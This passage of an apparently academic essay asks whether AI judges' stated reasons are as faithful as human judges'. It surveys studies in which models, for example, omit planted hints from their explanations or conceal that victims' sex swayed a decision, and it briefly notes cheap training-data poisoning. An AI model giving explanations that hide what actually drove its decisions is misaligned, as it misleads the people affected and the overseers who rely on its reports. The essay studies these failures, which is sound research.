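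A stated reason can also be true even when supplying what was missing doesn't change the decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are over the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. A model explains that they were refused because of their assets. They reduce their assets, apply again and are refused because of the home. The explanation was correct, but changing only the assets makes them look like an idle reason, just as the hospital stay did when a postal strike would have been enough by itself.

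Arunkumar had 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explain refusals under seven sets of rules covering public benefits and computer access. When a refusal had several possible grounds and the explanation fully stated at least one true reason, 37% of the time the applicant would still have been refused after fixing everything the explanation cited. Checking whether the cited reason was correct identified these incomplete explanations no better than chance. The strongest models did much better than the small ones, citing enough for the applicant to change the result in 92% to 99% of refusals with several possible grounds.

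In this experiment, a separate rule system made the decisions. The models saw its rules and only wrote the explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how faithfully a model explains its own decisions. It does show that a litigant may need to know every ground that was enough by itself to justify the decision, because fixing only one may not change the outcome.

### Explanations that help predict the next decision

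The most favourable evidence for models comes from testing whether their explanations help someone predict what they will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that an explanation should help in this way if it reveals how the model decides. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit, and to explain each answer.

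Other models then predicted its answer to a similar question in which one or two details were different, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error and scores 30%. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores zero, and one that lowers it scores below zero.

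All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to about 37%. Their explanations were also more useful for prediction than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The models' own explanations therefore apparently contained some information about how they in particular had decided, beyond a good guess at why anyone would give that answer.

Prediction is an imperfect test of faithfulness because a stated reason can stand in for the real one, as age did for ethnicity in Peters's example. Mayne and colleagues reduce this risk by changing details of the case, which can separate factors that usually go together, but a stated reason could still stand in for a hidden one that they did not vary. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the general point that no single measure of an explanation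 is sufficient for every task. Even the best explanations left almost two thirds of the prediction error.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next decision wrong after reading them. The rate was 6% to 9% for the larger, newer commercial models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

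This example shows both defects. The model did not disclose that the victims' sex influenced its decision, and its stated principle against active measures seems to have had no effect, since the model abandoned it when it would have protected men. A defendant who read only the first decision would have had no reason to suspect either defect.

Mayne and colleagues conclude, however, that models mostly have trouble explaining how they weigh the factors most relevant to the task. Concealed social bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. An AI judge that had trouble explaining how it weighed the factors might rightly cite the tenant's days in hospital and the length of the delay, but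 still give the next tenant a poor idea of how many days would be enough.

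## Is the gap between stated and actual grounds larger in models than in judges?

In the war-crimes appeal, at least 45% of the American judges' votes seem to have depended on the defendant's character, and almost none of the judges said so. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't acknowledge a planted hint about 75% of the time. These figures can't show whether models' reasons are at least as faithful as judges' reasons, as premise 3 of the parity argument claims, because the judges' figure is a share of all votes, while Claude's is a share only of the answers that a hint had changed.

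The experiments differ in other ways too. Reasonable judges could disagree about the war-crimes appeal, whereas many hint tests used multiple-choice questions with a right answer. A general's remorse is a much less direct influence than a note that the answer is C. Each judge voted only once, but a model can answer the same question thousands of times.

### A common measure

The formula for undisclosed influence that Gema and colleagues applied to models works equally well for judges. For a single factor, such as a litigant's likeability, it is

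$$u = c \times o,$$

where $c$ is the share of cases whose outcome the factor changes and $o$ is the share of those cases whose stated reasons omit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that likeability changes the outcome in 20% of the cases that a group of judges decides, and that they never mention it. Their rate is 20% × 100% = 20%. If likeability changes the outcome in 5% of a model's decisions on the same cases, and the model omits it in 60% of those, the model's rate is 5% × 60% = 3%.

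The model in this example is less biased and more candid than the judges, but a more candid decision-maker can still do worse. If likeability changed half of the model's decisions, its rate would be 30%, even though it would still disclose the influence more often than the judges did.

The omission share $o$ is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on which text counts as the reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. If a factor changed 5% of such a model's decisions, the rate of undisclosed influence would be 0.35% for litigants who received the chain of thought and 5% for those who received only the final answer. The final answer is the fairer comparison with a judicial opinion, since judges don't publish their private notes.

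The measured gap also depends on how admissions are scored, because an opinion can mention a factor without admitting that it had any influence, or even mention it to reject it. Zaman and Srivastava tested how well models could spot genuine admissions in chains of thought. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the admissions a small model reported, but with 80% of those GPT-4o reported. In *Lie to Me*, changing the scoring method raised the overall faithfulness rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

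The omission rate also varies with the factor that influenced the answer. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models often used a hint without mentioning it when the hint was a bare answer, but were more likely to write it out when it was an equation. A single omission rate for all models, or for all judges, would therefore mean little.

### Counting idle reasons

The product $u$ leaves out idle reasons, and including them can reverse the ranking. Suppose the judges and the model each write 100 four-reason opinions, and one in ten of the judges' reasons is idle, compared with four in ten of the model's.

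| Per 100 opinions | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed influences | 20 | 3 |
| Idle reasons | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 163 |

The model is now much worse if the two defects count equally, but they needn't. If one undisclosed influence is as bad as $w$ idle reasons, the judges' defects total $20w + 40$ and the model's total $3w + 160$, so the model does better only if $w$ is more than about seven. A losing party might accept a weight that high, because a hidden influence may have made her lose the case and an idle reason did not. A lawyer who uses published opinions to advise later clients might not.

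Models can be wrong about what their decisions depend on. Mayne, Kearns and Yang (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models for the smallest change to a case that would have reversed their decision. The models typically proposed a change too small to do so. For example, a model might refuse the tenant's late appeal and write that one more day in hospital would have been good cause, but refuse again when the file includes that day.

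### Two sufficient grounds

It is also easy to overcount idle reasons when a decision has two grounds that are each sufficient, like the hospital stay and the postal strike. If each ground is tested separately, both can look idle because the other still supports the decision. This counts against whichever decision-maker gives more independent grounds, and a careful judge may add a second ground in case a higher court rejects the first.

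A better test removes the grounds in every combination. With two grounds, the hospital stay and the strike, that takes four versions of the file, including one with neither. Four grounds require 16 versions and ten require 1,024, which is feasible for a model but not for judges, who would remember the case from earlier versions.

Even testing the full set of versions may not show whether a tribunal relied on both the hospital stay and the strike. It might have decided because of the hospital stay alone and added the strike to the opinion afterwards. If it would also have admitted an appeal based on the strike alone, the test results would be the same as if it had relied on both.

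### GPT-4o decides the war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* comes closest to comparing models and judges on the same task. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. Prompting the model to rule more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy, didn't work. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o always dismissed sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. Its votes were consistent with that reasoning.

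For this factor, $c$ is close to zero, so GPT-4o's rate of undisclosed influence must be too, whatever its opinions contain. Taking the observed gaps at face value, the judges' rate was at least 45% or 9%, depending on the sample. The result also favours GPT-4o on idle reasons, because the precedent affected its votes but had no detectable effect on the American judges' votes. If GPT-4o cited the precedent, the citation was probably not idle in general. Sadhu and colleagues got a worse result when they swapped the legal authorities given to smaller models.

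However, sympathy is a well-known human weakness, so a test of it will tend to favour a machine, just as a test of sensitivity to the wording of instructions would tend to favour judges. Posner and Saran varied only the defendant and the precedent, so their experiment could not detect whether something else, such as the order of the briefs, had a hidden influence on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's training data may also have included Spamann and Klöhn's study, which was published in 2016.

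*Silicon Formalism* (2026), by the same researchers, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, in which the court must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas or Nebraska. Some versions placed the court in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others placed it in South Dakota, where a flexible standard selects the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 followed the law every time in both. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner. The study counted any departure from the law as an error, but a judge who departs from the expected answer under a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows.

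A perfect score is good evidence that the law and the location of the accident affected GPT-5's decisions. But neither experiment tested whether the model's written reasons were faithful. That would have required removing the grounds it cited and searching for influences it did not mention. Posner said in the lecture that with AI "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

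Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer because they compared reasoning as well as outcomes. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they studied how lay people, legal professionals and three models handled conflicts between a legal rule and justice in the particular case. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, so the two at least matched. Unlike people, the models decided much the same way whether or not they had to give reasons. This suggests a model is less likely than Sedley's judge to change its decision while writing, though its reasons could still describe that decision correctly.

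### Asking people and models to explain their choices

Outside law, researchers have given people and models fairly similar tests of how well they explain their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the choice-blindness experiment with text. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot replies. On some trials, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 switches. Wu also told fifteen models, during a conversation, that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%.

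The models appear to have done far better than the people, but their test was easier. They still had both replies and their own earlier reasons in the conversation, while the people saw only the switched reply. When Wu removed the models' reasons and kept only their recorded choices, the share of switches DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every switch. When a user correctly recalled a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave way 91% of the time. Wu did not test people this way.

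Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people how much each factor mattered. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed in nine respects, then report how heavily they had weighed each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, where 1 is perfect agreement. People also judged their own weights more accurately than did observers who had seen all their choices.

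Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o. They trained it on examples of choices for 100 imaginary customers with random preferences, then asked how heavily it weighed each feature when choosing for them. The correlation between the weights it reported and those behind its choices was 0.54, rising to 0.74 after training on accurate reports about other customers. People's scores look higher, but the difference may be small, because Morris and colleagues calculated a separate score for each person, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the customers. The closest pooled figures for people are 0.52 to 0.74.

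The features in both experiments were easy to see and sensible to care about. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had no idea that the position of a pair of stockings could matter, never reported it. Likewise, a judge might know how much the length of a delay counted but not that a tenant's charm had counted too.

### Influences that a lawyer could guess

Even if undisclosed factors influenced judges and models equally often, Hill's objection that AI systems may discriminate in new ways would remain. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared guilt ratings from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Polish legal professionals and lay people on the same six simplified criminal cases. All four gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, which a trial lawyer would probably expect, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2.

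GPT-4o also had a bias that the people lacked. Asking it for a preliminary rating halfway through the evidence raised its final guilt rating, even when the second half favoured the defendant. In people, giving a preliminary rating strengthened the effect of whichever evidence came last. A defence lawyer probably wouldn't think to object that asking for a preliminary rating makes a guilty verdict more likely.

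GPT-5.2 did not show this quirk, and the effect of a preliminary rating on it was closer to the human pattern. That is encouraging, but it also means that what lawyers learn about one model may not apply to its successor. They also can't count on better instructions to help. When Bessis and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case, the effect of evidence order grew by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale.

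*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* describes a similar mixture of shared and new influences. Models and human mock jurors were both biased against white defendants, but the models also gave higher estimates of guilt when an alleged offence was reported quickly, which made little difference to people's estimates. That influence is not very strange, since the models seem to have assumed that a witness who reported sooner remembered better. These studies partly support Hill, although some of the new influences are easy to understand once someone has found them.

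Strange influences also make it harder to compare totals. Researchers can calculate $u$ only for a factor they have thought to vary, and they know far more about which irrelevant facts sway people than about which sway models. A model with a rate of 3% for likeability could have the same rate for each of seven odd features of the file. If those features affected different cases, their rates would add up to 21%.

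### The same mistake in every case

A court that uses one model for every case will repeat the same mistake wherever the same trigger appears, whereas the mistakes of many judges partly differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the same two fictional offenders, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Katz and Zamir also found far less variation among models' decisions than among people's. Consistency is usually good in a court, because two tenants with the same facts should get the same answer. But if a hidden factor leads a model to refuse 3% of 10,000 appeals, the 300 tenants affected might all be patients of one hospital whose records have an unusual layout.

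Consistency also makes a second hearing less useful. Suppose a hidden factor leads 20% of judges to refuse an appeal they should have admitted, and the tenant gets a complete rehearing before another judge. If the two judges' reactions are independent, both will refuse her only 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. If the same model rehears a case it wrongly refused, the same detail will usually produce the same refusal, so its rate of wrongful refusals stays close to 3%. One rehearing removes most of the model's advantage, and another would bring the judges' rate down to 0.8%.

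This calculation's assumptions favor judges. If most judges dislike the same kinds of people, as the gap between the two generals suggests, their reactions are not independent. Many appeals also don't reopen the facts. A court could also send the rehearing to a different company's model, although models trained on similar texts may share some mistakes.

Outsiders can sometimes create a shared mistake on purpose. A speaker at a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School cited research by Google computer scientists on planting false information in models. She said that for as little as $60, someone could buy expired web domains and fill them with misleading material that ends up in a model's training data and then in its answers. Someone who wanted to influence as many decisions by human judges would have to reach the judges separately.

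### How convincing the unfaithful text is

Two opinions can be equally unfaithful without being equally easy to detect. A judge who has to stretch the meaning of "good cause" to reach a result may leave a strained passage that the landlord's lawyer notices and attacks. A model may write the same passage smoothly. Posner thinks AI opinions are polished and can be hard to distinguish from human ones, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

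Better-written reasons are not always less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would change their own decisions, and the evidence they picked out was closer to what people would pick. But when the researchers guided models with a rationale, the explanations became more like human ones and less faithful. A court service that chose its instructions for a model by asking lawyers which opinions read best could also make the model's reasons less faithful without noticing.

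### An experiment that would settle it

No study has measured both $c$ and $o$ for judges and models on the same cases. Premise 3 is therefore unproven, and so is the critics' assumption that models are less faithful than judges. A suitable experiment would give both the same files, the same time limits where these make sense, and the same instructions to write an opinion for the losing party. The cases should resemble a court's ordinary caseload and include some easy ones.

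A judge can't decide the same case twice, but the method that Morris and colleagues used could help with this problem. Each judge would decide fifty short late appeals. The researchers would randomly vary legally relevant facts, such as the length of the hospital stay, along with details that typically sway people, such as the tenant's manner, and features more likely to affect a model, such as the order and layout of the documents. By varying all of these at once, they could estimate how much each one influenced each judge. The models would decide each of the same appeals repeatedly, so that the researchers could separate real influences from random variation.

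Lawyers who didn't know which opinions came from judges would mark whether each opinion admitted that a factor had influenced the outcome. To look for cited grounds that hadn't affected the outcome, the researchers would remove them from the files one at a time and in combination, then give the altered files to the same model or, for the human opinions, to other judges.

Readers could also predict a decision-maker's next ruling with and without reading its earlier opinions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that models' explanations improved people's predictions of how the models would answer altered questions. Running this test on judges as well would produce a score that doesn't depend on how anyone defines an admission.

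The experiment would have to be large. If about half of the appeals succeed, measuring a factor's effect to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about

$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

decisions with the factor and as many without it. That is 9,600 decisions, or fifty each from 192 judges, and somewhat more if one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other. Because the researchers would vary every factor independently, the same 9,600 decisions could serve for all of them.

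## Do published reasons bind later decisions even when they were insincere?

A published reason can affect future cases even if it was insincere. Suppose a tribunal admits a tenant's late appeal and cites the tenant's hospital stay as good cause, though the stay had little to do with the decision. The next tenant who misses a deadline while in hospital can still quote that opinion. If this is the main use of written reasons, an opinion can be valuable as a commitment even when it misstates why the tribunal decided as it did.

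### A reason covers more than one case

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, developed this view in his article *Giving Reasons* (1995). He starts by observing that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Admitting a tenant's late appeal settles only her dispute, but if the court's reason is that she was in hospital when the deadline passed, that reason also applies to everyone else who was in hospital at a deadline.

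Let $H(x)$ mean that $x$ was in hospital at the deadline, and $G(x)$ that $x$ had good cause for filing late. The decision about the tenant, $t$, establishes only $G(t)$. But $H(t)$ is a reason for $G(t)$ only if something like this holds:

$$\text{for every } x,\quad H(x) \rightarrow G(x).$$

A tribunal that rejected the general statement could not properly cite the hospital stay. By citing it, the tribunal commits itself to treating the next hospital patient the same way. Schauer regards this commitment as a presumption that a strong enough opposing reason can defeat.

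Suppose a second tenant files on day seventeen, after a hospital stay from day eleven to day sixteen. She is abrasive, and the same members, who liked the first tenant, would happily refuse her. She shows them their earlier opinion. They can admit her appeal, point to a relevant difference between the cases, or say that they got the first case wrong. They can't say that they liked only the first tenant, though that is the difference that bothers them. If they can find no other difference and won't disown the first decision, they have to admit the appeal because of the hospital stay. The published reason, which was only part of why they admitted the first appeal, is then the whole reason they admit the second.

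Insincere refusals have a similar drawback. If the members refuse the abrasive tenant on the ground that she had ten days at home before she fell ill, they will have to explain themselves when a charming tenant who also had ten days at home files late. Schauer accepts that such commitments sometimes produce a worse result in the case at hand. His book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* sympathetically presents legal reasoning as "somewhat resistant to always doing the right thing in the particular case".

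This helps the parity argument, because reasons don't have to be sincere to bind later decisions. The second tenant needs only the sentence about hospital stays, and doesn't need to know whether sympathy, a coin or a language model produced the first decision. But that sentence is useless to her if whoever decides her case can ignore it, so the view also requires a decision-maker whom she can hold to it. And if the first landlord lost because the tenant was charming, treating later landlords consistently doesn't correct the decision against him.

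### Whether people live up to their reasons

Peters argues that people tend to act in line with the reasons they have already given. Someone who says she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience can be criticized if she then hires someone with even less. To avoid that, she starts to give experience the weight she claimed it had. The reasons people give therefore shape their later decisions, and an explanation that was wrong at first can become accurate.

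Peters's evidence includes follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When the deceived participants later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had given reasons for, although they had originally rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment on political attitudes. They had people rate a policy statement, then told some of them that their rating applied to the opposite claim. Many didn't notice and defended the view they had just rejected. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

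These participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and the reasons still influenced what they did next. That is good evidence that insincerity doesn't prevent commitment, at least when the speaker doesn't notice it. Worryingly, though, an experimenter's trick had determined what the participants committed themselves to. A tribunal that rationalizes a decision with a bad reading of "good cause" might similarly come to believe that reading.

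Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This argument is weaker, because only someone who has seen both decisions can make that accusation, and a tenant who loses rarely sees other tenants' files.

### Whether judges do

Peters expects the effect to be strong in courts, where colleagues and lawyers check what judges say. Some evidence from the US Supreme Court fits this expectation. In *Personal Precedent at the Supreme Court* (2023), Re argues that judges' practice of following their own earlier views of the law by default plays a central role there, and should. According to a University of Virginia account of the article, the justices try not to disavow views they expressed in dissents, academic work or confirmation hearings because they don't want to look like opportunists.

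But a judge who follows her own earlier reasons may therefore depart from the court's. *Supreme Court Norms of Impersonality* criticizes "self stare decisis", a judge's habit of restating her dissent each time the issue returns (*stare decisis* means following precedent). Her consistency does not help a litigant who relies on the majority's published reasons.

Bail decisions in Houston also show that individual magistrates are more consistent with themselves than with each other. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 cases in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release a defendant without a cash payment. For 17 of the magistrates, a few simple rules based on factors such as age and previous warrants reproduced at least 85% of the decisions, after excluding cases that no good model could predict. In matched cases, a magistrate ruled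 the same way as before 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

The magistrates refused this kind of release in 82.5% of all cases, so two unrelated rulings would agree about $0.825^2 + 0.175^2 = 71\%$ of the time, which is more than the 55%. The matched cases were probably more evenly split than the rest, and the difference between the 55% and the 76% is more informative than either rate alone. The 76% also doesn't show that stated reasons influenced the rulings, because a magistrate who always distrusts young defendants will be consistent without ever giving a reason.

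The seven-country experiment on the war-crimes appeal is a more direct test, because the precedent came from the same tribunal the judges were supposedly sitting on. Precedent barely affected their votes. *Judges in the Lab*, the published version, adds that the judges' written reasons differed by country, but not between common-law and civil-law systems, even though common-law systems traditionally treat precedents as binding and civil-law systems give them less authority.

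Those judges had not written the precedent, so the experiment tests whether one judge's reasons bind another, rather than Peters's claim about people and their own reasons. Whether reasons bind other judges matters more to the second tenant, who may well appear before a different panel. The judges also faced no appeal if they ignored the precedent, whereas the courts that followed *Obergefell* faced reversal if they didn't. Commitments seem to hold best where someone can enforce them.

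### The ways out of a precedent

Even a court that takes precedent seriously has several ways to avoid being bound by its earlier reasons. The simplest is to issue nothing binding, either by giving no reasons, as many courts do, or by labeling the opinion non-precedential, as US federal appeals courts do in most of their cases. British first-tier tribunals can't formally bind one another. If the two tenants were before such a tribunal, the second could only argue that it should treat like cases alike.

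When a court does publish a binding opinion, only part of it binds. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), a statement of law counts as a holding in most jurisdictions only if it was necessary to the outcome, though lawyers dispute what "necessary" means. Later judges can't test whether the earlier judge would have decided differently without a given reason, so they look for what the written argument needed. If a judge tossed a coin and then justified the result by the hospital stay alone, the hospital stay is the holding, although it had no influence on the decision. If the opinion cites both the hospital stay and a postal strike, and either would have been enough, a later tribunal could try to dismiss each as unnecessary.

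A court can also *distinguish* a precedent, which means finding a relevant difference between the cases. Perhaps the second tenant went into hospital for an operation booked months before, and so could have filed early. A fair tribunal might rely on that real difference, but so could a tribunal that merely disliked her, and its opinion would read the same. Published reasons therefore restrain an insincere tribunal only to the extent that good distinctions are hard to find. If language models make plausible legal argument abundant, as Re predicts in his essay on artificial authorship, they will make plausible distinctions abundant too.

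Finally, a court with the authority to do so can overrule its earlier decision, as the US Supreme Court did in 2022 when it ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Precedent and Discretion* (2020) argues that recent justices' explanations of when to follow precedent create neither a system of following it nor a system without it. *Precedent as Permission* raises the possibility that precedent permits judges to follow earlier decisions but never requires them to. If so, the tribunal could rule against the second tenant without breaking any rule, even if she cited the first opinion.

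So published reasons bind human courts loosely. An AI judge wouldn't have to meet a standard of perfect adherence to match them.

### A model that starts afresh with each file

Deciding an appeal doesn't ordinarily change a language model's parameters, so its first opinion can influence its second only if someone trains it on that opinion or includes the opinion in the input. Peters similarly notes that when one program decides and a separate program explains, the explanations never feed back into the decisions, so nothing makes the two consistent. By contrast, a language model that writes its own opinions can take its earlier text as input.

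Consistency doesn't require memory. A pocket calculator gives the same answer each time without storing earlier ones, and GPT-5 selected the legally correct state's law every time in the car accident experiment. If a model reliably treated hospital stays as good cause, the second tenant might not care whether it had read the first opinion. To be that reliable, the rulings would have to stay the same when the question was repeated or reworded, and when the model was replaced.

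The reasons an AI system gives for a decision don't always hold when it is asked the same question again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a system picks the next piece of text, set to zero, all three sometimes named different winners when given exactly the same question again.

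National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a larger test that ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the range of consistency across the four models.

| Task | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying law to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
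| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | Below 26% |

Two runs counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the winner changed less often than these figures might suggest. This stricter measure is still the right one for commitments, because if a model admits the same appeal because of the hospital stay on one run and because of the short delay on another, the next tenant can't tell what the tribunal has committed itself to.

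The article argues that this variation is random noise, whereas human inconsistency tends to follow patterns. Noise is easier for a court to deal with. If a model admits a particular appeal on 80% of runs, two tenants with identical files would get the same result only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. If the court ran each file eleven times and adopted the majority result, and the runs were independent, the tenants would get the same result about 98% of the time.

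### Different words, different model

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help when the wording pushes every answer the same way. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation unit counts as a car "accessory". They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example asking whether the policy covered the customer, whether it did *not* cover the customer, and whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model answered "covered" to at least one wording and "not covered" to at least one other.

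That result is less damning than it looks, because some of the nine versions contained double negatives that confuse people too, and one inconsistent answer was enough to rule out a perfect score. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine in 68 of the 138 disputes. The others included the very old GPT-2 and several models with little or no training beyond predicting text, so today's models would probably do better. Still, when the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until they get the answer they want, as a clerk could do to refuse the second tenant by asking whether she *lacked* good cause.

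The test also shows why consistency alone is not enough. On the plainest version of the question, three models gave the same answer in all 138 disputes. Their answers were consistent but evidently did not depend on the facts.

Changing the model can reverse the answer. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) revisits an experiment by two other scholars on a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The original experiment used an OpenAI model that gave odds of more than 100 to 1 for the second filing. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, and the successor it recommended gave odds of more than 2 to 1 for the first filing on the same question. The successor's answer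 also changed with the phrase it was completing. It rated the first filing more likely in "the ___ filing", but the second five times as likely in "the date of the ___ filing".

These were also early models, and newer ones may agree with each other more often. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules were explicit, all 29 graders agreed. Where the rules did not address a point, the examiners split two to one between two defensible readings, but 22 of the models adopted the majority's reading or came close to it. A court that replaced one of those 22 models with another might notice little change in its rulings. However, grading exam answers is a narrower task than deciding appeals, and agreement among models does not help a litigant whose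 argument depends on the minority reading.

### Giving the model its earlier decisions

Because the model doesn't remember the court's earlier decisions on hospital stays, a search program could find them and add them to the file before the model decides the second tenant's appeal. This works only if the search finds the right decisions and the model responds to their content.

Posner and Saran give some reason for optimism, since they found that GPT-4o's votes in the war-crimes appeal depended on the precedent. But smaller models often cite authorities that don't affect their decisions, so a citation to the first tenant's case wouldn't prove that the model had followed it.

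The model may also respond to the wrong features of an earlier opinion. Grimmelman and colleagues found an example when they repeated a US judge's experiment. The judge had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. He got a yes, but they got a no, and they traced the difference to small variations in the wording of the model's first answer. If its definition ended with the phrase "other features", the model was three times more likely to count the trampoline than to exclude it. The model's earlier text did influence its later answer, as Peters would want, but through a phrase that was irrelevant to the question. A tenant whose case depends on an earlier opinion needs the model to follow the rule about hospital stays, regardless of the wording around it.

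A separate check could catch some of these failures. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes training a model on the relevant precedents and using it to test whether a judge's decision and reasoning are a plausible extrapolation from them. The proposal concerns human judges, but a court could apply the same check to a model's draft. The check would compare the new opinion with precedent, so the court could use it without knowing what motivated the judge or the model.

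### The court as the party that commits itself

A tribunal's published reasons commit the institution, so they still bind it when its members have retired and the second tenant appears before people who have never heard of the first. A court that used a language model could take on the same commitment by publishing the model's opinions as its own, letting litigants cite them, and treating an unexplained departure from them as an error, whichever model had written the earlier opinion.

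This answers the objection that a model can't make promises, since the model no longer has to. It also means losing Peters's personal mechanism, in which the person who gave a reason feels some pressure to live up to it. That loss matters if the mechanism works on judges, but there is little evidence that it makes them follow *the court's* reasons.

Replacing a model is riskier than replacing a judge in one way, because it could overrule a precedent without any announcement. A new judge who wants to abandon the hospital rule normally has to distinguish the earlier case or attack it openly, and lawyers can respond. A software update could make the court stop following the rule in every pending appeal at once, perhaps without the court knowing, while its new opinions still cited the old cases.

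The court could guard against this by running its earlier files through the new version before adopting it. If the court had decided 10,000 late appeals and the new version reversed 2% of them, staff would have 200 files to examine. Some reversals might correct old mistakes. But if the others all involved hospital patients, the court would have to keep the old version, retrain the new one, or publish a decision that changes the rule and explains why.

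## What does it add that a human judge answers personally for the reasons?

A court can adopt a model's opinions as its own commitments, but a losing party may also want to know who will answer for the ruling. A person or body is *answerable* for a decision if others can call on them to defend it and make them bear the consequences. A judge who signs an opinion is somewhat answerable for it even if it is a rationalization, while a language model has no job or salary to lose. So a critic of AI judges could grant that judges and models rationalize equally often, and still object that nobody is answerable for the model's rationalizations.

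### What a judge risks by signing

Suppose a judge signs the opinion that admits the tenant's late appeal. The landlord can complain about her by name, and lawyers and newspapers can criticize her reading of "good cause". If she often reads rules carelessly, her reputation will suffer and she may miss a promotion. A disciplinary body can investigate her conduct, and in extreme cases she can lose her office, as Judge Shull did in Virginia. She also lives under the law she applies, so if she rents a home and misses a deadline because of illness, another tribunal may apply her reading of the rule to her.

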